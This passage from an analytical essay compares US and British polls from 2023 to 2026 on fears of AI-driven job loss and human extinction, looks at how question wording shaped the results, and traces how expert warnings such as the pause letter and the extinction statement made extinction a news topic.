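Polls find more concern when they ask about jobs in general. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 Americans in August 2025, reported by BusinessWorld, 71% were concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently". That wording makes it easy to agree, since "too many" already implies a bad outcome. In the same poll, 77% were concerned about AI being used to stir up political chaos, 61% about the electricity it needs, and two-thirds about people giving up human relationships for AI companions. Because most of the dangers in the poll worried a majority, the 71% for jobs is less striking than it would be on its own.

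Other pollsters got similar results in 2026 with more neutral wording. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether advances in AI were likely to decrease or increase job opportunities. According to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, 70% expected a decrease, including 81% of Gen Z, the youngest adults. In May, CBS News (2026) found that most Americans, younger and older alike, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the same poll, 78% said AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 68% said the companies were trying to make people's tasks easier.

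Monmouth's unchanged figure of about 73% came from a question that combined jobs with the economy, but opinions on the two can differ a good deal. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI mostly hurt American job creation and 42% thought it mostly hurt the national economy (Balara, 2026), so at least 14% saw harm to jobs but not to the economy. Privacy was a more common complaint than either, at 63%.

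The figures are much lower when pollsters ask people about themselves. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned about what AI could do to their own jobs, less than half the share of all adults who expected fewer jobs. In the Fox News poll, 30% thought AI hurt their own lives. Quinnipiac's poll a year earlier also found that Americans expected job losses but workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear.

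Gallup's series on obsolescence, which reached 27% in September 2026 according to Saad, is the longest record of this personal fear. In 2023, Gallup found that 22% of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, while 31% worried about losing benefits, 24% about having their wages cut and 20% about being laid off. Obsolescence was the only one of six job worries to have risen significantly since 2021. Among workers with a college education it had risen from 8% to 20%, close to the 24% among other workers, whose worry hardly changed.

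The view that job loss remained the larger fear can only be about jobs in general, not people's own jobs. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, twice the share of workers who told Gallup that August that they worried about their own job becoming obsolete. The comparison is rough, because YouGov's figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned and covers all adults, not just workers. Even so, such a large gap makes it hard to argue that most people were too worried about their own livelihoods to worry about extinction.

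The fairest comparison is probably between two dangers to society, and in that comparison job loss did lead in 2023. But people's views on society-wide job loss partly reflect what they expect to happen in the economy, and some who expect job losses may not fear them much. A retired person, for example, may predict fewer jobs by 2040 without worrying about it.

### Whether the gap has closed

Pollsters asked about both subjects again in the autumn of 2026. The table shows results from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll, and the AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

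| Poll | Losing control or human survival | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September | Most worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Americans are also concerned that AI may take jobs |
| Quinnipiac, September | 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 70% expect fewer job opportunities (asked in March) |
| AP-NORC, October | About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI "stays under human control" | About as many say the same about protecting the country's workforce |

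Taken at face value, the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC results show the two fears about equally common. That looks like a big change from January 2023, when Monmouth's figure for worry about jobs was 18 points higher than its figure for worry about humanity's existence. The CBS News poll found a majority worried about AI acting on its own, but that majority could be larger or smaller than the share worried about jobs.

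There are good reasons to doubt that the change was so large. All of these polls let people express concern about both dangers, which can hide a clear order of priority. In the 2023 survey in the AI Impacts catalogue, 71% were concerned about jobs and 67% about AI becoming uncontrollable, yet job loss led by 11 and 14 points on the lists that year. Job loss could therefore still be well ahead when people have to choose, despite the near-tie on separate ratings in 2026.

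Quinnipiac's two figures are also hard to compare. One measures whether people expected fewer jobs, the other whether they were concerned about a threat to human survival, and people can expect something without being concerned about it, or the reverse. Of the 73% who were concerned, about half (38% of all adults) were very concerned and the rest somewhat concerned. The questions were six months apart, and warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news shortly before the second. The 73% probably includes many people who had human misuse of AI in mind.

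The AP-NORC poll is better on this point because it asked the same people about both subjects in the same format. Respondents didn't rate everything as important, since only about half gave the two highest ratings to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer gave them to competing with China. Human control and protecting workers were evidently both high priorities, but "about eight in ten" is too approximate to show which was higher.

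The gap has probably narrowed on questions that name each danger separately. We would need a repeat of the British or American question from 2023 to know whether it has also narrowed on questions that list several dangers together. These results give no sign that loss of control has overtaken job loss when people must choose between them.

### The reply that jobs are familiar and near

People who take loss of control more seriously can argue that job loss tops the lists because machines have replaced workers for centuries and everyone can picture it happening soon. People think about a burst pipe more often than a house fire, but they know the fire would be worse. Similarly, they may rank job loss first and still consider loss of control the graver outcome.

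A person could reasonably consider job loss the greater risk while believing that losing control of AI would be far worse if it happened. Suppose someone puts the chance of mass job loss at 60% and the chance of losing control at 2%, and thinks losing control would be ten times as bad. If mass job loss counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.6 from job loss and 0.2 from loss of control. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents seem to have reasoned similarly about the accident that kills a tenth of humanity.

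The reply is therefore right that the lists are weak evidence of how grave people think loss of control would be. Its explanation of why job loss ranks higher is less convincing, particularly the claim that job loss is near. The unemployment rate was only 4.2% in July 2025, just before the poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned about permanent job losses. Gallup's series also shows that most workers did not worry that technology would take their own jobs. For most people, mass unemployment caused by AI was still a prediction, as loss of control was.

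Familiarity is a better explanation. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters for the AP-NORC story that losing jobs, including his own, was his main concern about AI. He could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 all day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone, but said of that danger, "I don't know where it's going to land." His answer illustrates how someone can have both fears and find one much easier to imagine, though one driver can't show what the public thinks. The explanation also fits tests of campaign messages in which the messages about jobs did best.

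Public First came closer than the other pollsters to asking how serious people thought the danger was. It listed seven dangers and asked its American respondents which carried a real risk of leading to a breakdown in human civilisation within fifty years. They could choose as many as they liked, so choosing another danger didn't prevent them from choosing AI.

| Danger | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 66% |
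| Major international war | 56% |
| Global pandemic | 50% |
| Climate change | 47% |
| Terrorism | 44% |
| Asteroid strike | 29% |
| Artificial intelligence | 28% |

AI tied for last with an asteroid strike, an unfamiliar event. This counts against the idea that most Americans already saw AI as a threat to civilisation but had more pressing worries. It doesn't refute that idea, because whether people call something "a real risk" also depends on how likely they think the breakdown is. Someone could consider an asteroid strike catastrophic but leave it out as too improbable. The survey also took place before the warnings of 2023, so more people might choose AI now. To measure only how serious people think each outcome is, a pollster would have to ask them to suppose it had happened and say how bad it would be.

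The AP-NORC ratings are the best support for the reply, because many people who would put job loss first on a list evidently also want the government to prevent loss of control over AI.

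## The view that question wording produced much of the alarm

Sceptics doubt that the public had a definite fear of extinction that pollsters could measure and compare with other fears about AI. They argue that few people in 2023 had a settled opinion on whether AI might end humanity, so many respondents formed an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question largely determined it.

Many Americans knew little about AI. In August 2023, only 33% told Pew Research Center (2023) that they had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26% in December 2022. In May, Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023) reported that about one in six had used a generative AI program such as ChatGPT. In June, 42% of respondents to YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) said they never used AI tools, and another 17% weren't sure how often they did, perhaps because they didn't know what counted as AI. Rethink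 Priorities (2023), which polled Americans about AI in April, warned that pollsters still had work to do to ensure they were collecting meaningful attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions".

Two polls taken three months apart found opposite balances of opinion on whether AI would do more good than harm. In January, 9% of Americans told Monmouth University that they expected more good than harm, and 41% expected more harm than good. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Americans are unlikely to have warmed to AI that much during the months in which the pause letter was published. Rethink Priorities pointed out that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. Its own question also offered more intermediate answers between good and harm.

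Polls had this problem before 2023. AI Impacts notes that half the respondents in a 2017 poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, while respondents in a 2018 survey ranked AI near the bottom of 15 global risks. AI Impacts concludes in its catalogue that some people say AI will have enormous consequences when a pollster raises the idea, but answer other questions as if they had never thought of it.

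### One statement in a Reuters/Ipsos poll

The sceptics' best example is the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, in which 61% saw a risk to humanity's future. Ipsos (2023) interviewed 4,415 adults online between 9 and 15 May and asked how far they agreed with a single statement. The table gives the statement's exact words in three parts.

| Part of the statement | What a person accepts by agreeing |
|---|---|
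| "The uncontrollable effects of artificial intelligence (AI)" | AI has effects that people can't control |
| "could be so harmful" | Those effects might do great harm |
| "that it may risk the future of humankind" | The harm might endanger humanity's future |

Respondents had to accept or reject the whole statement at once. Someone who thought that AI was controllable, but that an uncontrollable AI would be disastrous, had no good answer. The statement also included both "could" and "may", so someone who put the danger at one in a million could honestly agree. And "the future of humankind" might mean extinction, a permanent dictatorship or only worse lives for future generations.

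Only 26% strongly agreed that AI might put humankind at risk, and another 35% somewhat agreed, for a total of 61%. A further 22% disagreed and 17% didn't know. In the same set of questions, 52% agreed that AI "is bad for humanity", so at least 9% of the sample saw a possible risk to humankind but did not agree that AI is bad for it. For that group at least, agreement about the risk seems to reflect openness to a possibility more than alarm.

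The other statements in the set may have pushed agreement up. Respondents also agreed that people would ultimately be unable to control AI's unpredictable consequences (67%) and that companies should pay a penalty for replacing workers with AI (62%). None of the four statements was favourable to AI. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which pollsters call acquiescence, and a set that leans one way makes this habit look like hostility. Another Ipsos poll, in late April, used a statement favourable to AI, that it would create new jobs to make up for the lost ones. Americans split evenly, 39% on each side, although in June 54% told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs and only 12% that it would increase it.

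Acquiescence can't explain the whole 61%, since Ipsos's respondents did not agree with every statement. They split 41% to 41%, for example, on whether Republicans' concern about the national debt was insincere. But people can take their answer to that question from their party, and in May 2023 neither party had given its supporters a position on AI and extinction.

News reports then removed the hedges, turning a possible threat into an actual one. Reuters' headline was *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, although the story kept the word "could". The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023) said that 61% "believed AI is a threat". The Reuters story also shortened a result unrelated to AI. It reported that 82% were worried about the risk of a recession, but Ipsos had asked how concerned people would be about a recession *if* the government defaulted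 on its debt.

### Two estimates of the chance of extinction

Polls that asked for a number, which should in theory avoid such ambiguity, still got very different answers. Public First's median in March 2023 was a 1% chance of extinction within a hundred years. In June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and got a median of 15%.

Public First's respondents chose from six fixed options or answered "don't know":

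| Chance of extinction | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Don't know | 28% |

About 71% of the sample gave an estimate, so the median falls 35.5 points up from the lowest option. The two lowest options account for 34 points and the third brings the total to 45, so the median is the third option, 1 in 100. If two people in every hundred had chosen 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the median would have been ten times smaller.

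Rethink Priorities asked respondents to supply a percentage themselves. That format could have raised the median for several reasons:

- A list gives hints. Half of Public First's options were 1% or lower, so a person with no idea who picked something near the middle would have chosen a small number.
- People rarely think of fractions of a percent unprompted. "1 in 10,000" is easy to pick from a list, but few people would write 0.01%.
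- People often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea.
- Public First let people say that they didn't know, and more than a quarter did. Suppose it had insisted on an estimate and all of them had chosen 1 in 10 or higher. The median would have jumped from 1% to 10%, though nobody had changed their mind.

The longer period in Public First's question should have made its estimates higher, so the difference in dates can't explain the gap. The timing and samples may explain part of it. Rethink Priorities ran its poll within days of the extinction statement and asked about that statement in the same survey. It recruited volunteers through Prolific, then used a statistical model to adjust their answers to the make-up of the American population. But Rethink Priorities had used the same recruitment and modelling in April, when it offered verbal options instead of numbers, and by its own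 account an estimated 66% then called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June only about 13% would have given a probability of exactly zero. (The April questions covered 10 and 50 years, so the longer period in June accounts for some of this.)

The two polls also disagree less than their medians suggest. Answers varied widely in both. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities poll was about 1%, but the mean was 26% because a minority gave very high numbers. Among Public First's respondents who gave an estimate, 37% put the chance at 1 in 10 or more, compared with somewhat over half in the Rethink Priorities poll. That difference is real, but much smaller than the fifteenfold gap between the medians. Rethink Priorities advised against summarising such answers in one figure and expected them to depend heavily on the response options.

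Some of the people who gave very low estimates had reasons for them. Public First asked those who answered below 1 in 100 to choose their reasons from a list. The most common, chosen by 53%, was that something else was more likely to destroy civilisation, although that is a better explanation for ranking AI low among threats than for giving it a low probability. The list also showed that 39% thought the idea sounded like science fiction, 34% doubted that AI could defeat humanity and 28% doubted that it would want to. Only 4% said they had chosen their estimate by mistake. However, people can improvise reasons too when they pick them from a list.

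### Three polls on the extinction statement

The extinction statement is a better test because three polls used the same sentence within seven weeks. Each asked Americans whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority".

| Poll | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 1–5 June 2023 | 2,000 adult citizens | 55% | 18% | 27% |
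| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% | 19% |

The first two results differ mainly in how many people took a side. In YouGov's poll, the 27% who didn't take one all answered "not sure". Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 12% chose, and found both more agreement and more disagreement than YouGov did. It also asked the same people whether they *supported* the statement, and 58% did, so changing the verb from "agree" to "support" made almost no difference.

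The 70% is harder to explain. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that wants to slow AI development, published the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. YouGov did the interviewing, as it had for the June poll that found 55%. The 15-point difference is far larger than its margin of error, which is 4.2 points based on the two polls' stated margins. Disagreement also fell from 18% to 11%, when it should have risen or held steady if the extra agreement had come only from unsure people making up their minds.

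Voters may differ from other citizens, and opinion may have moved over the summer. The surrounding questions may also have mattered. According to AI Impacts, AIPI gave respondents brief arguments before many of its survey questions, and asked whether AI might make people dumber, undermine meaning in their lives or accidentally cause a catastrophe. If some of these came before the extinction statement, they would have made people gloomier.

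AIPI says its purpose is to "gauge and shape" public opinion, and its release presents the results in the most alarming way. It announced that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Judging by the AI Impacts catalogue, that figure seems to combine voters who were extremely concerned (24%), very concerned (19%) and somewhat concerned (33%). The top two groups total 43%. The interviews may have been sound, but a reader who saw only the release would think three-quarters of voters held a belief that AIPI apparently hadn't asked about.

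Later reports can add to the problem by using one poll as the national figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AIPI's 70% with the roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates who agreed with the statement in a 2024 survey. Using YouGov's 55% instead would have halved the gap between students and the nation.

More people agreed than disagreed in other countries too. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports that Deltapoll asked people in nine countries about the statement that October, including Britain and the United States. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and disagreement never exceeded 13%. Agreement in the United States was therefore at most 56%, at least 14 points below AIPI's figure.

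Even so, the statement is easy to agree with, because it assumes there is some risk of extinction, and few people will say that the world should neglect such a risk. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree may not support the policies needed to make AI as high a priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

### YouGov removes the leading questions

If wording produced the alarm, a more careful question should have reduced it. YouGov tested this in April 2023, after readers criticised its first poll on AI and the end of the human race.

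In that poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov (2023) found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. But respondents had already answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about the pause letter, which YouGov introduced by quoting the letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question to the end. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, and then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. Respondents could also say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity, and the one in ten who did skipped the question about concern.

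The result was 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the total was 46% both times. This is good evidence that the leading questions did not create the concern. The smaller poll had a margin of error of about three points, so the effect of those questions can't have been large unless something else in the new design cancelled it out.

YouGov changed several things at once, and asking people to consider nine ways for humanity to end could have raised concern at the same time as removing the pause letter lowered it. There is a hint of this in the second poll. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, 43% were concerned. When it then named the causes one by one, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, and 83% about at least one of the nine. Anyone concerned that nuclear war will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end, so naming a cause evidently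 makes people more concerned, or at least more willing to say so.

YouGov tested the pause question more rigorously, by assigning respondents at random to one of three wordings.

| Wording | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original wording, quoting the pause letter | 61% | 19% |
| Original wording plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but its test could rule out only a very large one. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly 7.5 points, so quoting the letter could have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it slightly.

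The difference was larger where the wording was identical. Support on the original question fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, more than the margin of error of about 5.3 points. The first poll came out when the letter was recent news, and it asked about superhuman intelligence before it asked this question. Timing or question order therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the phrases critics complained about.

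Other pollsters found less support for a pause. YouGov had told respondents that "more than 1,000" technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said "some" had and added that others disagreed. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition. AIPI asked about a "legally enforced" pause and found 49% support and 25% opposition. In all of these polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more. Support on the plain question also held steady, at 57% in April, 56% in June and 58% in August. Sceptics can reply that the total could stay steady even if individuals answered at random, because their changes would cancel out. Settling this would require interviewing the same people again.

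Support for stronger measures depended much more on the question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that 63% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In Public First's poll, only 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea, and 48% thought it was a bad one. A research ban would stop scientists from working, whereas a ban on smarter-than-human AI would prevent a frightening machine that doesn't yet exist.

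Views on AI in general also seem to have become firmer. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, asked Americans and Europeans whether AI requires careful management. According to AI Impacts, 91% agreed and 3% disagreed, compared with 83% and 5% in 2018, so the share who took neither side fell from 12% to 6%. But probably few people would oppose careful management of anything, and respondents could agree that AI needs it without having a view on extinction.

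Age differences are another reason to think that the answers weren't random. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. There was no age gap for nuclear weapons or world war. But the gap was about as wide for an alien invasion, so young people may simply have been more willing to express concern about exotic dangers.

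### Where AI ranks among threats to survival

Rankings avoid part of this problem. If naming a danger raises concern, it should do so for every danger on the list, and the order can still be informative. These are the shares of Americans in YouGov's second poll who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause of extinction:

| Cause | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
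| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

The bottom of the list gives a rough idea of how much concern the question format itself creates. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending the human race, so the 46% for AI probably also includes some concern created by the format. But AI was 21 points ahead of aliens and much closer to climate change, which suggests that many respondents took it more seriously than a fictional threat.

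AI's exact rank depended on the question. The same respondents put it fifth for concern but seventh for likelihood, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to end humanity. An act of God showed the opposite pattern, with 62% thinking it likely and only 42% concerned. Respondents evidently distinguished concern from likelihood. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take YouGov's question to be about how likely the outcome was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt.

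In Rethink Priorities' April poll, only 4% called AI the most likely cause of extinction, while an estimated 42% chose nuclear war and 8% a pandemic. Climate change and an asteroid also ranked above AI. AI ranked low on other lists too. In Public First's poll, 56% were worried about the dangers of AI over the next fifty years, but it ranked sixth of seven items. When Fox News asked voters about 16 issues, 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI, which ranked 13th.

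AI's low rank shows that it was not the public's leading fear for human survival, but it doesn't show that question wording produced the concern. People may even have played down their fear to avoid seeming "unhinged", as Rethink Priorities put it. To check, the group asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. Their average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Some people may have hidden their own fear, or respondents may just have overestimated other people's.

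### Which findings hold under different wordings

The 2023 results sort fairly well by how much they changed from one question to another.

| Finding about Americans in 2023 | Results under different wordings | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| More people supported a pause in AI development than opposed it | 49–69% against 13–25% | Yes |
| More people agreed than disagreed with the extinction statement | 55–70% against 11–26% | Yes |
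| AI ranked below nuclear war and climate change as a danger to human survival | Same order with YouGov and Rethink Priorities | Yes |
| More people expected AI to cut jobs than to add them | 54% to 12% (YouGov), but a tie on whether new jobs would make up for lost ones (Ipsos) | Mostly |
| A majority feared that AI threatened humanity | 46% (YouGov) to 76% (AIPI) | No |
| The typical American put the chance of extinction from AI at a particular number | Median of 1% or 15% | No |
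| More people expected harm than good from AI | 41% to 9% (Monmouth), but 31% to 48% (Rethink Priorities) | No |

The findings that hold are about direction or order, while most of those that fail depend on a precise share. Sceptics are therefore right to distrust any single percentage from 2023, including the famous 61%. But every prompted question, including the one YouGov rewrote to answer its critics, found a lot of concern, so sceptics would be wrong to conclude that there was none.

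Wording also doesn't explain the growth in alarm well, since Monmouth in the United States and YouGov in Britain both found rises when they repeated their own questions. A biased question can make the figure too high on both dates, but it can't easily produce a rise between them. The sceptics' one good reply is that if people with no settled view answer with whatever they have heard lately, the same question will get more alarmed answers after a few months of alarming headlines. The rise would then be real, but it would reflect the news more than a change in what people believed.

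## The view that expert warnings made extinction a public subject

Many of the alarming headlines of 2023 reported warnings from eminent people in AI, and on one view those warnings made extinction a public subject. People had talked about AI ending humanity for decades, but in 2023 prize-winning scientists and the heads of leading AI companies warned of it within a few months of one another, and governments responded.

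This view is mainly about how much attention extinction received, so its defenders have to show that the warnings put it in the news and on government agendas. Whether the public also became more afraid is a separate question, and a harder one for them.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but the press picked it up a week later. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter brought famous supporters to one side of an argument among specialists, and it made a demand that the companies would have to accept or refuse. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its story.

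Also on 29 March, *Time* magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter. He thought its proposed six-month pause was far too short and wanted large training runs shut down everywhere. He predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". A Fox News reporter quoted those words in a question at the White House press briefing the next day, and the question drew laughter.

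Geoffrey Hinton's warnings were harder to dismiss because he had helped build the technology and no longer worked for a company that sold it. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google and could now speak freely about AI's dangers. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British newspaper coverage of the subject, treats Hinton as the new voice of that year.

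OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, seven weeks after the pause letter. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs. He said that the technology could "go quite wrong" only after another witness pointed out that he hadn't named his worst fear.

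That misreading would have been difficult two weeks later, when the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May with Altman's signature. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio also signed. The *Statement on AI Risk* lists Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a member of the US Congress and professors from Chinese universities among the other signatories.

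The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded within days. He said that people would be concerned by the reports of an existential risk and that the government was "looking very carefully at this", a remark YouGov quoted alongside its June poll. In early June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers reported that a government adviser had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament.

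Governments took up the subject in milder terms than the scientists who had raised it. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of unintended problems of control, but did not use the word "extinction". In a speech a week earlier, Sunak had said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in extreme and unlikely cases, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

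The link between the warning and governments is the best-documented part of the case, because Sunak and von der Leyen referred to the statement or to reports of it. But it wasn't the only influence on them. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, before the statement came out, and the account of the meeting that they and the government published already listed existential threats among AI's risks.

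### Why one sentence travelled further than a letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) differs a good deal in wording from the extinction statement, though the two are often treated as instances of the same warning. The table compares their texts.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that replace us, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
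| Comparisons | Human cloning, eugenics and other technologies that society has restrained | Pandemics and nuclear war |
| Request | A six-month halt, or a government moratorium if companies refuse, followed by new regulators, liability rules and research funding | That reducing the risk should be a global priority |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | All signed |

The letter raises jobs and loss of control in the same short series of questions, as reasons for the same pause, and never uses the word "extinction". A reporter could reasonably lead a summary of it with misinformation, unemployment or runaway machines, and a reader could support it because of any of them. The extinction statement didn't allow that choice, because extinction is the only AI risk it names. It doesn't mention loss of control or any other way AI might kill everyone.

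According to an article reposted by The Living Library, the Center for AI Safety deliberately chose "extinction" over "existential risk", which would have produced a "Rorschach-test type of statement" that readers could interpret however they liked. This was a sensible worry, because pollsters and officials used "existential" loosely that year.

The statement's brevity made it easier to sign and to report. People who disagreed about a pause, regulation or how AI might cause a catastrophe could all accept one sentence that took no position on these questions. A news story could also quote it in full. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted it "in its entirety" and noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

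The signatures made the warning news because companies don't usually announce that their product might kill everyone. When three of them appeared to do so, journalists could report it without judging whether the claim was true. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* described the world's biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison", though Meta's leaders hadn't signed. Critics said such warnings served the companies' interests, but stories about that criticism were also about extinction. CJR, an American magazine about journalism, observed that June that experts might not agree on whether AI was an existential threat, but that their debate alone seemed to make AI an existential question. Reporters might have to get used to covering it that way.

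The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gave readers a sense of scale. Most of them had no idea what a dangerous AI would look like, but they had just lived through a pandemic. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the two risks should have similar priority. A person could think nuclear war much more likely and still agree with that, for instance because so few people were working on AI risk.

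The official reaction then gave reporters a second story. When a prime minister responds to a warning, a political correspondent can cover it without knowing any computer science, and each report repeats the original claim. Nerlich's British articles end with a headline from *The Times* about the United States joining Sunak's summit to rein in "existential" AI risk. YouGov's June poll, which opened with the warnings and then reported public concern, provided a third story. The cycle had begun earlier, when the Center's press release cited the Reuters/Ipsos poll of mid-May as a sign of "growing public sentiment". One poll can't show growth, but the citation shows how warnings and polls could make each other more newsworthy.

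### The warnings that came before

Warnings from famous people were not enough to make extinction a public subject in the mid-2010s. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. One of the three, Max Tegmark, later helped to launch the pause letter, and another, Stuart Russell, signed the extinction statement. Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in the same year, so the comparison with nuclear weapons also predates 2023. British newspapers reported these warnings, yet the share of people in Britain who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction was 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022.

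*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides a baseline for newspaper coverage. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from the more than three million articles the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and marked which hopes and fears from a list it contained. Loss of control of AI came up 231 times in the thirty years, or fewer than eight times a year, but its share of articles about AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. The fear of AI displacing workers also rose sharply, so *Times* readers were meeting both fears more often well before ChatGPT.

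The count is rough. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if a single worker applied it, because many themes were so rare that a stricter rule would have missed too much. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. A single newspaper is also a narrow basis for studying public perception, although the fear of losing control followed a similar trend in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015. Overall, the newspaper ran two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones.

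Coverage of AI in the *Times* took off in late 2009, and Fast and Horvitz could not say why. Neural networks were making rapid progress at the time. The paper had also just run a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists who were debating whether research should have limits, in case humans lost control. Expert warnings and technical progress thus arrived together in 2009, just as they did in 2023, and a count of articles couldn't separate them then either. (Horvitz had helped to lead that discussion, and signed the extinction statement 14 years later as Microsoft's chief scientific officer.)

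Nerlich searched the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" together with AI, and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. About 200 were in British newspapers, the first in 2007. Interest began to rise around 2017, well before the warnings of 2023. The count includes articles expressing scepticism as well as alarm, and it would miss articles that mentioned only extinction, so it is best read as a record of one technical term entering the press.

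Defenders of the expert-warning view say the early warnings had so little effect on the public because they came from the wrong people. Hawking was a physicist, Musk made cars, and most people had never heard of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, whereas the signatories of 2023 were building the systems they warned about. Another explanation is that the public could not yet use ChatGPT, so talk of superhuman machines was easy to dismiss as science fiction.

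Altman's record favours the second explanation. The sentence that Senator Blumenthal read out came from a blog post Altman wrote in 2015, but it reached the Senate only eight years later, after a chatbot had gained a vast number of users. The comparison is imperfect because in early 2015 Altman ran an investment firm and OpenAI did not yet exist, but it suggests that expert warnings needed a visible technology to gain public attention. The two explanations are compatible, and the most plausible version of the expert-warning view is probably that people became interested in AI because of ChatGPT and experts then told them what to worry about.

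### How much of the news was about extinction

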